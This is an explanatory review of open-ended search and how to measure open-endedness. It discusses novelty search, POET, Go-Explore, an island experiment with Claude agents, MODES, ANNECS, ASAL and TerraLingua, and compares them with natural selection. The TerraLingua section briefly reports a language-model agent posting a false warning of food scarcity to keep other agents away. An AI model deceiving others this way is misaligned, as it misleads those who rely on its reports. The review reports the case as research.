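*Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warns that when the space of behaviours is large, novelty search, which looks for new behaviour, can spend most of its resources in regions that will never lead to promising solutions. Suppose a designer describes each behaviour by two numbers and divides the range of each into ten. There are then 100 kinds of behaviour, and a search with 250,000 trials might find them all. With ten numbers there are ten billion kinds, and the same search can reach at most 0.0025 per cent of them.

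Novelty search can work even with a long description. Lehman and Stanley's 400-number description worked well in the hard maze, presumably because the walls limited the routes a robot could take. Novelty search mostly failed there when they removed two walls or described robots only by their distance from the goal.

A score can make up for some of this. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) describes quality diversity as looking for diverse solutions first and then maximising their quality. In the maze with the misleading corridor, such a search can store the robot that reaches the bend without storing every useless variation. The Darwin Gödel Machine also did better when it used an archive and a benchmark score than when it always built on the top scorer.

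Keeping a variety of candidates may not require a separate reward for variety. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues that deceptive problems can be solved without an explicit mechanism for maintaining diversity. Most experiments have compared novelty search or quality diversity with a search that follows a single score, and few with a search that follows several. In the corridor maze, a designer could reward some robots for ending close to the goal and others for travelling a long way without hitting a wall. The robot at the bend would survive because it did well on distance travelled, even though both scores are objectives. So when novelty search beats a search that follows a single score, the problem may be the choice of score rather than the use of objectives.

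### Obstacle courses and Atari games

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), by Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley, describes a system that invents obstacle courses, none of which is the final goal, and trains a simulated two-legged walker on each. The system regularly alters existing courses to make new ones and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker when another does better.

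POET eventually solved some very hard courses. When the researchers trained new walkers directly on those courses, the walkers failed. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* explains this by saying that earlier courses can serve as stepping stones. A walker might need to learn something on a course with stumps before it could manage one with gaps.

This was important evidence that direct training can fail where a varied history succeeds. But it has the same bias as the attempt to breed the same pictures twice, because the test courses were ones POET had already generated and solved. POET might also have failed on a course designed by someone else. Each walker also trained on a score for its current course, so POET is stronger evidence for moving between goals than for having none.

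Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021, dealt with a related problem in games such as Montezuma's Revenge. An exploring agent often finds a promising place, wanders off and can't get back. Go-Explore stores the different situations it has reached, returns to one of them, explores from there and adds any new ones it finds. Its success showed the value of preserving stepping stones. But it wasn't a search without an objective, because it used the game's score to choose between different ways of reaching the same situation.

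### Thirty hours without a task

Cloos and colleagues had thirteen agents spend 30 hours on a simulated island without a task. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that had already learned a great deal from human writing, whereas POET's walkers and Go-Explore's game players began with almost no knowledge of the world. The island and each agent's context reset every hour, so an agent could carry experience forward only in its files.

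The researchers then gave each agent four tasks, with an hour and a fresh copy of the island for each task. Thirteen inexperienced copies of the agents, whose memory files held only the instructions for using those files, attempted the same tasks. The Spire is the island's highest point.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
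| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | Similar overall; every agent got above 4 blocks |

The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to discover that a rock produces new blocks when it lands hard enough. The designers put this in deliberately. While writing the simulator's code, a language model added the rule that makes a block thrown in mid-jump fly so high, which the designers had not asked for.

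Cloos and colleagues edited the agents' notes to test whether the notes explained the results. When they deleted every mention of the rock technique from one agent's files, its average number of towers fell from six to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. When they deleted another agent's notes on mid-jump throws, it lost its fast method of throwing blocks onto the Spire. It then got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them by hand. A third agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note.

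The researchers tested each version five times on each task. They edited only three agents, which they had selected, so the tests show that notes can carry a skill or a mistake, but not how often this happens. Mistakes can also persist. One agent recorded as verified that jumping was useless for climbing, and spent most of its 30 hours laying out pictures on the ground. It never climbed a platform, even in the later tests, where one task was to get objects onto the Spire.

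The experiment doesn't test the stronger claim, because it didn't compare free exploration with goal-directed practice. The comparison agents were inexperienced, so the results show only that free exploration is better than no experience. Agents that had spent 30 hours practising the four tasks might have done better, or they might have kept stacking the original 12 blocks and never tried throwing the rock. In Craftax, Keller and colleagues' free explorers needed more steps in total than an agent trained on the task from the start.

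One inexperienced agent's hour on the tower task shows how a goal and free exploration can work together. The agent built two towers, concluded that this was the maximum possible, and went exploring. It climbed a plateau to fetch the rock, which it called a fun challenge, and then noticed that a new block had appeared. It threw the rock repeatedly to make more blocks, and built five towers. The agent discovered how to make blocks while exploring, but the task gave it a reason to build towers with them.

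### How free the agents were

The file that described the agents as curious and easily bored may have steered them. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They did not compare these agents' scores on the four tasks. These agents still had instructions to label hypotheses in their memory files and note what would confirm or refute each one. If they stopped, an automatic message asked them to keep doing whatever they wanted. The instructions and the message encourage an agent to keep busy and run experiments, though neither names a specific activity.

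The model mattered more. Five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 took up far fewer activities, even though they received the full instructions, including the description of a curious character. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. The island and the instructions are therefore not enough to produce the variety seen with Opus 4.7. Some of that variety presumably comes from what Opus 4.7 learned about human play and from how Anthropic trained it, though the three groups also used different coding software.

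This makes the agents more like OMNI, which relies on people's sense of what is interesting, than like novelty search. Although they had no assigned objective, they often set their own goals, much as Stanley did once he had seen wheels in the alien's face. One tried to reach the Spire in its first hour, failed, and succeeded an hour later after finding that it could use the rock as a step. Another set out to put a block on each of the island's eleven platforms in one session.

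The measure of variety also has a weakness. Opus 4.7 classified the agents' activities using a fixed list of labels, such as tower, mandala, basketball and bowling, which the researchers had drawn up after watching recordings. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the list limits how much variety they can detect. Two agents could spend their time very differently and still receive the same labels, so the absence of a clear difference is weak evidence that the description of a curious character had no effect. The four task scores don't have this problem because they count towers, blocks, objects and time.

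### Choosing the targets first

A fair test would fix the goals before either search begins and give both searches the same effort. For pictures, the goals could come from the list of common objects that Earle and colleagues used to score their archives. Half the sessions could run freely, while each of the others tried to breed one named object. Aiming for any skull, instead of one exact skull, would also be fairer to the search with a goal. Researchers could then score both archives on the complete list, using human judges to guard against pictures that a model can classify but people can't recognise.

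People who had not seen the first experiment could write new tasks for the island. Some tasks should depend on a technique that looks irrelevant, as throwing a rock does to building a tower. One group of agents would spend 30 hours exploring freely, a second would practise half of the tasks, and a third would alternate between the two. All three groups would then attempt every task, including those that no group had practised.

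Lehman and Stanley's stronger claim predicts that the free explorers would win even on the practised tasks, at least where success depends on an unlikely technique. If the free explorers won only on the unpractised tasks, free exploration would be a good way to prepare for unknown goals but a poor way to reach a known one. If the alternating group won on both, the best policy would be to keep the goal but sometimes explore without it.

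## Can progress be measured without an external target?

A test with a list of goals fixed in advance gives a system no credit for anything else it does. This is a serious gap, because an open-ended system is supposed to produce things nobody thought to list.

Other measures have a similar problem. Before counting anything, researchers have to decide what to count, such as species, pictures or solved tasks, and how to tell two of them apart. For example, someone who tracked early land animals by leg length would have missed the origin of flight.

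Measures also differ in whether they track change, accumulation or improvement. A system changes if what it produces now differs from what it produced before. It accumulates if its later products keep and build on earlier ones, and improves if its later products do something better. In the four-room building, the screen in room B changes forever but accumulates nothing. An agent that uses the rule from room C to understand the machine in room D has accumulated knowledge. It has improved if the standard is how much it can predict, but perhaps not if it is how much food the agent gets.

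Improvement needs a standard, because one thing can be better than another only in some respect. Researchers who want to avoid an external target therefore usually measure change and accumulation, which don't need one. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) suggests also tracking whether the parts of a system perform more and more functions. This is closer to measuring improvement, but someone has to decide what counts as a function.

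Change alone is easy to produce. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) discusses a fixed program that computes each state of a world from the last one plus the output of a pseudorandom generator. To an observer inside that world, the states may look new forever. A program that lists every possible state doesn't show progress either. A very short program can print all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 binary digits, because it never has to reject any.

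### Counting what selection keeps

In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and their collaborators looked for a way to compare evolving software with life on Earth. Their evolutionary activity statistics try to separate the effects of selection from those of luck. Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, applies them to a simulated ecology called Ecolab:

1. The researcher chooses the components to count, in this case species.
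2. The program runs the ecology and records the size of each species' population.
3. Alongside it, the program runs a neutral "shadow" with selection turned off. It takes the changes in population from the real run and deals them out among the shadow species at random.
4. Whenever a species has more members than its shadow, the program adds the difference to that species' activity.

If a species has 100 members and its shadow has 40, the species gains 60 units of activity per step, or 600 in ten steps. A species with 30 members whose shadow has 40 gains nothing.

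Bedau's classification uses the number of species, their average accumulated activity, and the rate at which new species cross a threshold of activity. In the highest class, new species keep crossing the threshold and diversity grows without limit. Standish reports that Bedau found this pattern in the fossil record of roughly the last half-billion years, but not in the artificial worlds he tested, including Tierra, a population of computer programs that copy themselves.

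The shadow run is a good defence against noise. When Standish set Ecolab's mutation rate very high, species came and went too quickly to build up any activity. But the statistics can also give a high score to a system that has stopped changing. The species with 100 members and a shadow of 40 gains 60 units per step even if it never changes, so after 1,000 steps it has 60,000. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) points out that one such component makes the average activity rise indefinitely. Alastair Channon proposed using the median instead, which helps unless more than half of the components are equally stable.

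A rising value also doesn't show what caused the rise. Standish notes that the fossil record covers the break-up of a supercontinent into six continents. If the number of species on a landmass grows with its area to the power 0.3, six equal and isolated continents would hold 6^0.7, or about 3.5, times as many species as one continent of the same total area. Standish calls this calculation rough, but the effect could account for much of the growth in diversity since the Permian period. Geography may therefore have helped put the biosphere in the highest class.

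Dolson and colleagues think that sorting systems into open-ended and not open-ended has been largely unproductive, and they treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. Their toolbox, MODES, also avoids the shadow run, which is hard to build because the researcher has to find and randomise every event in which selection acts. MODES counts only organisms that still have living descendants a set number of generations later. Where possible, it also reduces each genome to the parts that affect fitness. It then computes four numbers:

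- Change is the number of lasting types that were absent at the previous check.
- Novelty is the number of lasting types that were absent at every earlier check.
- Complexity is the largest number of fitness-relevant positions in any lasting type's genome.
- Ecology is the variety of lasting types, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each type's share of the population.

Suppose the lasting types are A and B at the first check, B and C at the second, and A and C at the third. At the third check, change is 1 because A was absent at the second, but novelty is 0 because both types have appeared before. If A and C are equally common, ecology is 1 bit. If 7 positions in A's genome affect its fitness and 5 in C's do, complexity is 7, the larger of the two counts.

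These numbers are most useful for comparing versions of the same world. Lisa Soros used an early form of MODES to study Chromaria, where coloured creatures must find a patch that matches them before they can reproduce. Each creature then settles and becomes part of the environment for later ones. Soros removed several features one at a time, including the matching requirement, and concluded that change and novelty depended on all of them.

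*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still lists evolutionary activity and MODES as the only two broad sets of measures for open-ended evolution. Neither measures whether the things that last are interesting. A world could score high on novelty and complexity by producing longer and longer versions of the same thing.

### Solved courses and unfamiliar pictures

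Enhanced POET, a 2020 version of the obstacle-course system by Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues, introduced a measure called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. To count, a course must be neither too easy nor too hard when the system creates it, judged against all the walkers so far, and a walker must later solve it. If the system creates 50 courses, of which 20 are too easy and 15 others remain unsolved, ANNECS is 15. The original POET's count eventually levelled off. Enhanced POET could generate a much wider range of terrain, and its count was still rising when the run ended.

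ANNECS excludes random terrain that no walker can cross and trivial variations on easy courses. But a system could raise it indefinitely by making each gap slightly wider than its walkers can manage and then training them to cross it. A gap a few centimetres wider adds as much to the count as an entirely new kind of obstacle. ANNECS also has a target. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated society, observes that POET always optimises for completing the course.

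ASAL, which Akarsh Kumar, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't require a task. It searches for simulations that keep looking new to a neural network already trained on pictures and their captions. The network turns each frame of a simulation into a list of numbers, z, called an embedding. The score for open-endedness is in effect

average over t of [ distance from z_t to the nearest earlier z ]

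A simulation's novelty can be scored without an external target by averaging each frame's distance from the nearest earlier frame. If three successive frames lie at 0, 3 and 4 on a line, the second is 3 from its nearest predecessor and the third is 1, so the score is 2. A simulation that starts repeating itself early scores close to zero. Kumar and colleagues used this score to find cellular automata (grids of cells that update by simple rules) that kept looking new for longer than the Game of Life.

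This is novelty search within one history, with a trained network in place of the designer's behaviour description. The network can detect differences that nobody listed, and it may treat all static as much the same. But dense, noise-like pictures probably inflated the semantic-coverage score in Earle and colleagues' version of Picbreeder, so a trained network doesn't reliably protect against noise. It also compares only appearances, so the two skulls that Kumar and colleagues later compared would be almost no distance apart, although only one of the networks that generated them had reusable parts.

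ASAL's score can't stay high forever, either. Each embedding is a list of a fixed number of values, scaled to lie on the surface of a sphere. Only a limited number of points fit on that surface if they must all stay at least some fixed distance apart, so over an endless run the average distance must shrink towards zero, whatever the simulation does. The score is useful for comparing runs of the same length, but no system could be open-ended in the long run by this standard.

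### A dull world that keeps growing

Arend Hintze argued against existing definitions in 2019 using a very simple world, which *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) describes. Every agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a path encoded in its genome, a sequence of left, right and forward instructions. An agent earns points for each square it crosses, but fewer points the more agents have crossed that square, so it scores well by going where the others don't.

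The genomes' complexity, measured by their size after compression, grew exponentially over the generations. So did diversity, measured by the number of edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another. Hintze claimed that the world met all the requirements that several earlier papers had set for open-ended evolution. Yet it contained only agents walking along increasingly complicated paths. He concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity better and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.

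Part of the problem is that compressed size, as a measure of complexity, rewards randomness. A thousand identical moves compress to almost nothing, while a thousand random choices among three moves need about 1,600 bits. A genome can therefore score highly by being long and irregular. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) defines open-ended evolution as evolution in which every time t is followed by some later time t′ with greater complexity, C(t′) > C(t). But its main results require C to be low for random objects, which is not true of compressed size.

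Taylor's objection would remain even with a better measure of complexity, because he distinguishes exploring a space of possibilities from finding something that opens up a larger space. Hintze's agents can only explore, since each gene directly specifies a move and the world has no physics through which a move could acquire a new use. Taylor contrasts this with simulated creatures whose bodies interact with physical surroundings, so that the same genes can have effects nobody wrote into them. He also disputes that Hintze's world meets the requirements he set out in earlier work.

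Taylor adds that reaching a high level of complexity and continuing to innovate are different goals. Tierra produced complex and varied programs early on, then stopped producing significant innovations, and this failure first led people to study open-endedness. His distinction explains why Hintze's world is dull, and it could help someone design a better one. But an observer still has to recognise when a larger space has opened up, so the distinction doesn't provide a score.

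### Changing the measure along with the system

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that no fixed score could measure progress in an open-ended system, because any measure relies on a model of what the system can do, and an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model. In *Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry* (2020), they define three kinds of novelty by their effect on the model. In simplified form, variation fits the existing model, innovation requires a new model of the same type, and emergence requires a new type of model. If the model of an animal is a list of four leg lengths, a longer leg is variation, a fifth leg is innovation, and a spoken language is emergence.

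Stepney and Hickinbotham study Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of symbols act as small programs that copy one another. Parasites arise that are copied without copying anything in return, and the other strings evolve defences. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report in their *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* that Stepney and Hickinbotham began with general measures, mainly a version of evolutionary activity, and then wrote specific ones for the innovations they had noticed. The two conclude that the study of any open-ended system will have to start with general measures and then add specific ones.

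Their argument is convincing as a warning about any single fixed score, but adding new measures creates two problems. If researchers may add measures after seeing what happened, they can nearly always find one that rises. To address this, they could write the new measure after one run and then test it on fresh runs. Comparisons over time also become unreliable, because a higher score may come from the new measure and not from the system. Researchers can reduce this problem by applying each new measure to the old recordings, just as an agent seeking compression progress must test both models on the same history.

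### A society and its anthropologist

*TerraLingua*, mainly by researchers at the company Cognizant, replaces most of the specialised formulas with a language model that interprets the system afterwards. The researchers put 20 agents, each run by a small language model from DeepSeek, on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents had to collect food and could talk, share or steal energy, reproduce and write notes. Each agent lived for at most 100 steps, but its notes could remain for others to read, move, edit or destroy. A run ended after 3,000 steps, or earlier if all the agents died.

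Two Claude models acted as a separate observer, the "AI anthropologist", and read the logs. They tagged behaviour such as cooperation and conflict, described the groups that had formed, and scored each new note from 0 to 5 for novelty compared with all earlier ones. They also traced the notes' ancestry by examining what each author had seen and remembered. The agents couldn't game these judgements because they had no access to them.

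The agents wrote resource lists, plans for dividing up the map and instructions for sharing energy. In one run, notes ordering everyone to report to a command hub provoked several manifestos for freedom, and then a new threat against unauthorised collaboration. One agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south. According to its recorded reasoning, it did this to keep others away. The table shows averages over five runs for four of the eight conditions. "Highly novel" means a score above 4.2. Complexity combines four measures of the text, such as the range of vocabulary and the depth of the grammar.

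| Condition | Steps survived | Notes per agent | Highly novel notes | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.62 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Agents can't read notes | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% | 0.60 |

Agents encouraged to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected to eat and soon died out. With plentiful food, the share of highly novel notes was five times as high as in the standard condition, but the longest line of descent among the notes averaged 102 links, compared with 175 in the standard condition. The researchers conclude that novelty alone is a misleading measure because noise can also produce it. They also require persistence, long lines of descent and rising complexity, and judge that the standard condition meets this combined test.

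Accumulation is the right thing to look for, but the figures are hard to compare. The standard runs lasted four times as long as those with plentiful food, so their notes had more time to form long chains. Per step, the chains grew faster with plentiful food, adding roughly one link every four steps, compared with one every ten in the standard runs. Chains can also grow through trivial edits, and most notes had a novelty score of zero. The novelty scores also depend on timing. "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because it came at the start of a run, when there was almost nothing to compare it with.

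The experiment also shows that accumulation can occur without improvement. Populations that couldn't read notes survived longest, which the researchers attribute to the lighter load on the agents' language model. The accumulated notes therefore did not help by the standard of survival, but they did by the standard of cooperation, because agents that couldn't read notes were the least altruistic and the most aggressive.

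The anthropologist can describe things that nobody anticipated, which a formula can't do. But the researchers developed the anthropologist's tags and rating scales from early trial runs, then kept them unchanged for the main experiment. This made the runs comparable but sacrificed the flexibility that Stepney and Hickinbotham call for. The researchers compared the anthropologist's analyses with human assessments and acknowledge that it can misclassify events.

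### Fewer parts and more combinations

Another way to detect accumulation is to examine how objects are built. *AssemblyCA* (2023) applies assembly theory to patterns that agents produce with cellular automata. The theory counts the fewest joins needed to build an object from basic units, reusing any piece already made. The string ABABABAB takes three joins: A and B make AB, two of those make ABAB, and two of those make the whole. A string of eight different letters takes seven. *AssemblyCA* combines this count with the number of copies of the object. A single complicated object may be an accident, but many identical ones suggest that something is selecting or reproducing them. Noise therefore scores low because it rarely repeats itself, but a meaningless pattern could still raise the score if a machine printed many copies of it.

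Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, argue that a collection of stepping stones, such as the archive of a novelty search, mostly lets an agent repeat a whole skill in a similar situation. They want the agent to break its skills into primitives, small reusable operations such as comparing two things or retrieving the nearest match, and to learn rules for combining them. If P is the set of primitives and C the ways of combining them, the closure L(P, C) is everything the agent can build. In their framework, the agent makes progress when P gets smaller and its primitives more reusable, while L(P, C) comes to include deeper and more varied combinations.

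Suppose an agent has ten separate routines, each for one task, and then discovers that all ten are sequences of up to three steps drawn from the same four operations. Four operations allow 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 such sequences, so the agent now has fewer parts and can do far more with them. This measure gives a reason to value the rule in room C before anyone knows its use, as long as the rule can be combined with other things.

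Reach is easy to get, however, if the measure ignores what is within it. The seven programming instructions in one of Herrmann and Schmidhuber's experiments can already express any computation. An agent that started with them would have very few parts and unlimited reach, so by a simple count it would have nothing left to achieve. Yet it could do almost nothing useful, because the hard part is finding the right combination. Momennejad and Raileanu require the parts to work across different families of environments, and they describe exploration as a search for the right parts and the right ways to join them. Both requirements make the measure more meaningful, but someone then has to choose the environments and decide which combinations are right.

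### Exploring first and taking a test later

Many researchers compromise by letting an agent explore without a task and testing it afterwards on tasks it has not seen, as Baldassarre recommends. If Q is the collection from which they draw the tasks, the agent's progress is

average score on Q after exploring − average score on Q before exploring

With suitable controls, testing an agent on tasks it didn't know about while exploring can establish that exploration left it with something it can use. One control is a fresh copy of the agent, which shows what it could do without exploring. Another is a copy that acted at random for the same length of time, which shows whether the intrinsic reward mattered. The test measures improvement, not just change, and the agent can't aim for the tasks while it explores.

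The result still depends on Q. Suppose one agent solves 90 per cent of lever puzzles and 30 per cent of throwing tasks, while another solves 50 and 80 per cent. If the test has equal numbers of each, the second agent scores higher, by 65 per cent to 60. If it has four lever puzzles for every throwing task, the first scores higher, by 78 to 56. The choice of tasks can also leave out a whole activity, as in the island study, where none of the four tests measured the pictures that one agent laid out on the ground.

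Testing agents on every conceivable task would not avoid the problem of choosing which tasks count, because every way of behaving would get the same average score. For each task that rewards turning left at some point, another rewards turning right. A test can distinguish between agents only because it leaves most tasks out.

Researchers can make the result less dependent on how they weight the tasks by reporting each task separately. If an agent gets better at some tasks and worse at none, it has improved however anyone weights them. But agents often gain one ability and lose another, and even when nothing gets worse, the conclusion covers only the tasks on the list.

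A test can also turn into a target without any agent seeing it. Suppose researchers try 24 intrinsic rewards, test the resulting agents on Q and keep the reward with the highest score. They have selected the reward by its results on Q, much as Singh and colleagues selected rewards by fitness. Some of the winner's lead will also be luck. If all 24 rewards are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best will still score about 10 points above the average. Researchers need a second set of tasks to check the winner, preferably written by people who haven't seen the first set or watched the agents explore.

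Of the measures here, only ANNECS and later testing provide direct evidence of improvement. Both rely on someone's definition of success, just as Zhu and Van Roy's bit-equivalent relies on a reward. The other measures don't need such a definition because they track change or accumulation.

| Measure | What a high or rising value can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary activity | Selection favours some components more than chance would | Whether those components are still changing |
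| MODES | Lasting types are new, varied or more elaborate | Whether they are more than longer versions of the same thing |
| ANNECS | The system keeps solving courses that were once too hard for it | Whether the courses differ in any important way |
| ASAL | A simulation keeps looking different to one trained network | Whether anything accumulates, or changes out of sight |
| Ancestry of notes | Later notes build on earlier ones | Whether the later ones are better |
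| Assembly and copy number | Something repeatedly produces objects that are hard to build | Whether the objects do anything |
| Fewer parts, wider reach | An agent could recombine what it has learned | Whether it can find the combinations worth making |
| Later testing on unseen tasks | Exploration improved performance on tasks of that kind | The value of anything the tasks leave out |

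## How novelty and curiosity compare with natural selection

Life on Earth has been diversifying for about 3.8 billion years without being given a task, which encourages supporters of both novelty search and curiosity rewards. But natural selection favours variants that leave more copies, even if those variants do nothing new and their carriers learn nothing. The table compares the three pressures on five points.

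| | Natural selection | Novelty search | Curiosity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody; it follows from what survives and reproduces | The designer, through the behaviour description | The designer, through the formula for surprise or learning |
| Absolute or relative | Relative: a variant spreads if it reproduces faster than average | Relative to the population and the archive | Relative to what this agent already knows |
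| What it discards | Variants that leave fewer copies, with any ability only they had | Behaviour like earlier behaviour, however useful | Nothing for good; the agent spends its time elsewhere |
| What happens as a variant spreads | Its advantage may grow, shrink or stay the same | Its score falls | Nothing, unless this agent learns from it |
| What it acts on | A population, over generations | A population, over generations | One learner, within its life |

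Novelty search and curiosity rewards are closer to animal breeding than to natural selection, because a person chooses the standard by which agents are judged. Ordinary robots go through a similar process since, as Baldassarre points out, later robots are more likely to share a robot's design if it achieves its user's goals.

Curiosity changes what an agent does, while novelty search and natural selection change which agents exist. If Singh and colleagues are right about why animals explore, animal curiosity is a product of natural selection rather than an alternative to it.

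### One generation with two types

A simple rule describes how selection changes a population. A type's next share is its present share times its score, divided by the population's mean score:

p′ = p × f / f̄

Suppose one type makes up 90 per cent of a population and another the remaining 10 per cent. Under natural selection, each type's score is its fitness, say 1.1 for the common type and 1.0 for the rare one. A simple way to reward rarity is to score each type by the share of the population that is unlike it, which gives the common type 0.1 and the rare type 0.9.

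| Score | Common type | Rare type | Mean | Shares in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.09 | 90.8% and 9.2% |
| Rarity | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 50% and 50% |

If the fitness values stay the same, the common type makes up about 99.9 per cent of the population after 50 generations. Under the rarity score, any mixture of the two types becomes an even split in one generation, because each type's share multiplied by its score is p × (1 − p). This happens whatever the types do, so even a rare type of robot that falls over at once would rise to 50 per cent.

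A reward for rarity protects rare variants from being displaced by common ones, but it can't separate promising variants from useless ones. It also doesn't create new variants, so two types at 50 per cent each stay there until a mutation produces a third. If the third type starts at 1 per cent, its share nearly doubles in the next generation.

Natural selection sometimes favours rarity too. If birds learn to look for the most common colour of moth, moths of a rare colour survive more often until they become common themselves. But selection favours rarity only where the surroundings make it useful, whereas the rarity score rewards it everywhere.

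Novelty search also compares each candidate with an archive of past behaviours. Suppose a way of crawling was common early in the search, died out, and now reappears in one robot. It scores low because the archive contains it, even though it is rare in the present population. Two behaviours that each make up half the population also score low once the archive holds examples of them, so the search keeps moving away from both. Lehman and Stanley say that the archive in effect prevents the search from returning to earlier behaviours. Natural selection has no such archive, and a body shape that died out long ago can evolve again and succeed.

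### Arms races and passive spread

Biologists disagree about whether selection for better designs explains why some organisms have become so complex. The zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1979 that arms races between lineages drive improvement. Faster foxes make speed more valuable to rabbits, and vice versa. Both can keep getting faster without leaving more offspring than before, because each one's opponent is getting faster too.

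Machine learning offers some support for this view. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) notes that an agent competing against other learners faces a harder task every time one of them learns something useful. Programs such as AlphaZero became very strong at board games in this way, by playing against themselves. The paper also points out that eyes have evolved independently at least fifty times, which would be hard to explain if lineages changed without direction.

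However, an arms race improves only what helps in the contest. Foxes and rabbits may evolve to run faster only until the extra energy needed outweighs the benefit. The race doesn't require either to become more complex or do anything new.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould offered a different explanation of the trend in *Full House* (1996). Life began close to the lowest complexity possible for a living thing, so it could spread only towards greater complexity. Suppose every lineage starts at a complexity of 1 and then goes up or down by one step with equal probability, except that a lineage at 1 stays there instead of going down. The mean rises to 1.5 after one step and 1.75 after two, and the most complex lineages reach 3. Yet half of the lineages are still at 1, and those above 1 are as likely to go down as up. Gould emphasised that bacteria remain the most common form of life.

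Lehman and Stanley drew on this passive view in their 2008 case for novelty search. They also cited the biologist Michael Lynch and the artificial-life researcher Thomas Miconi, who go further and argue that selection can hold complexity back. Evolution can explore further only from designs that are already fit, so selection may create the same problem as deception in a maze by removing less fit designs that would have led to the next innovation.

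### How to tell a driven trend from a passive one

Gould and his opponents both expect average complexity to rise, so a rising average doesn't show which view is right. In 1994 the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea set out three tests to distinguish driven trends from passive ones. In a driven trend, lineages tend to become more complex, whatever their current level of complexity. In a passive trend, they have no such tendency, and the average rises only because lineages can't fall below a minimum complexity.

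- **The minimum.** In a driven trend, the simplest members of the group should become more complex over time. In a passive trend, the minimum should stay where it is.
- **Ancestors and descendants.** Researchers compare pairs that are well above the lower limit. If 70 descendants out of 100 are more complex than their ancestors, the trend is probably driven. If about 50 are, it is probably passive.
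- **Subgroups.** The whole group usually has many simple members and a long tail of complex ones. Researchers take smaller branches of the family tree from the tail. In a driven trend, these branches should be lopsided in the same direction. In a passive trend they should not, because their members are too far from the lower limit for it to affect them.

The fossil evidence favours different answers in different cases. For life as a whole, bacteria have kept the minimum complexity low, as Gould's explanation predicts. In 1993, McShea compared the backbones of fossil and living mammals, measuring complexity by how much the vertebrae differ from one another, and found no general tendency for it to increase. But a 1999 study of ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, found that the seams in their shells became more complex far more often than simpler, which suggests a driven trend.

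Selection can be at work even when a trend is passive. It may favour more complex backbones in some species and simpler ones in others, and the two effects can cancel out. McShea's tests detect a general bias in the direction of change, not its cause, so they can't show how much selection contributed to any particular organ, such as the eye.

Even if Gould is right, natural evolution gives only limited support to novelty search. Novelty search selects the candidates that differ most from what has already been found, whereas passive spread doesn't reward difference. Lehman and Stanley describe their method as an accelerated version of the passive process, but the acceleration comes from selection for novelty, which is generally absent in nature.

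### Can the capacity to evolve rise by itself?

Passive spread could also affect how easily organisms evolve. Lehman and Stanley (2013) used simulations in *Evolvability Is Inevitable* to test whether evolvability can rise without any pressure to adapt. They define evolvability as the capacity to produce heritable variation in form or behaviour.

In the simplest model, 40,000 organisms start on the same square of a grid. Each square stands for a niche, or way of life. An organism's evolvability is its chance of moving to a neighbouring square in each generation, and it starts at 5 per cent. Offspring inherit this number, with occasional small random changes. No organism has any advantage over another.

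After 3,000 generations, the average evolvability of the organisms had not changed significantly, but the average over occupied squares had risen. Suppose nine organisms with an evolvability of 0.04 are on the starting square, and one with 0.10 is on a distant square. The average is 0.046 over organisms and 0.07 over squares. A biologist who studied one typical organism from each niche could wrongly conclude that organisms in general had become more evolvable.

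The second version starts with one organism. Every organism has two offspring, but each square can hold only five organisms, and the program discards any further arrivals. Average evolvability across organisms also rises in this version, because organisms that reach an empty square can leave more descendants. Lehman and Stanley found the same pattern in simulated robots whose niches were the places where they finished in a maze. As a control, they assigned robots to niches at random, and these robots ended up significantly less evolvable than those with niches based on where they finished.

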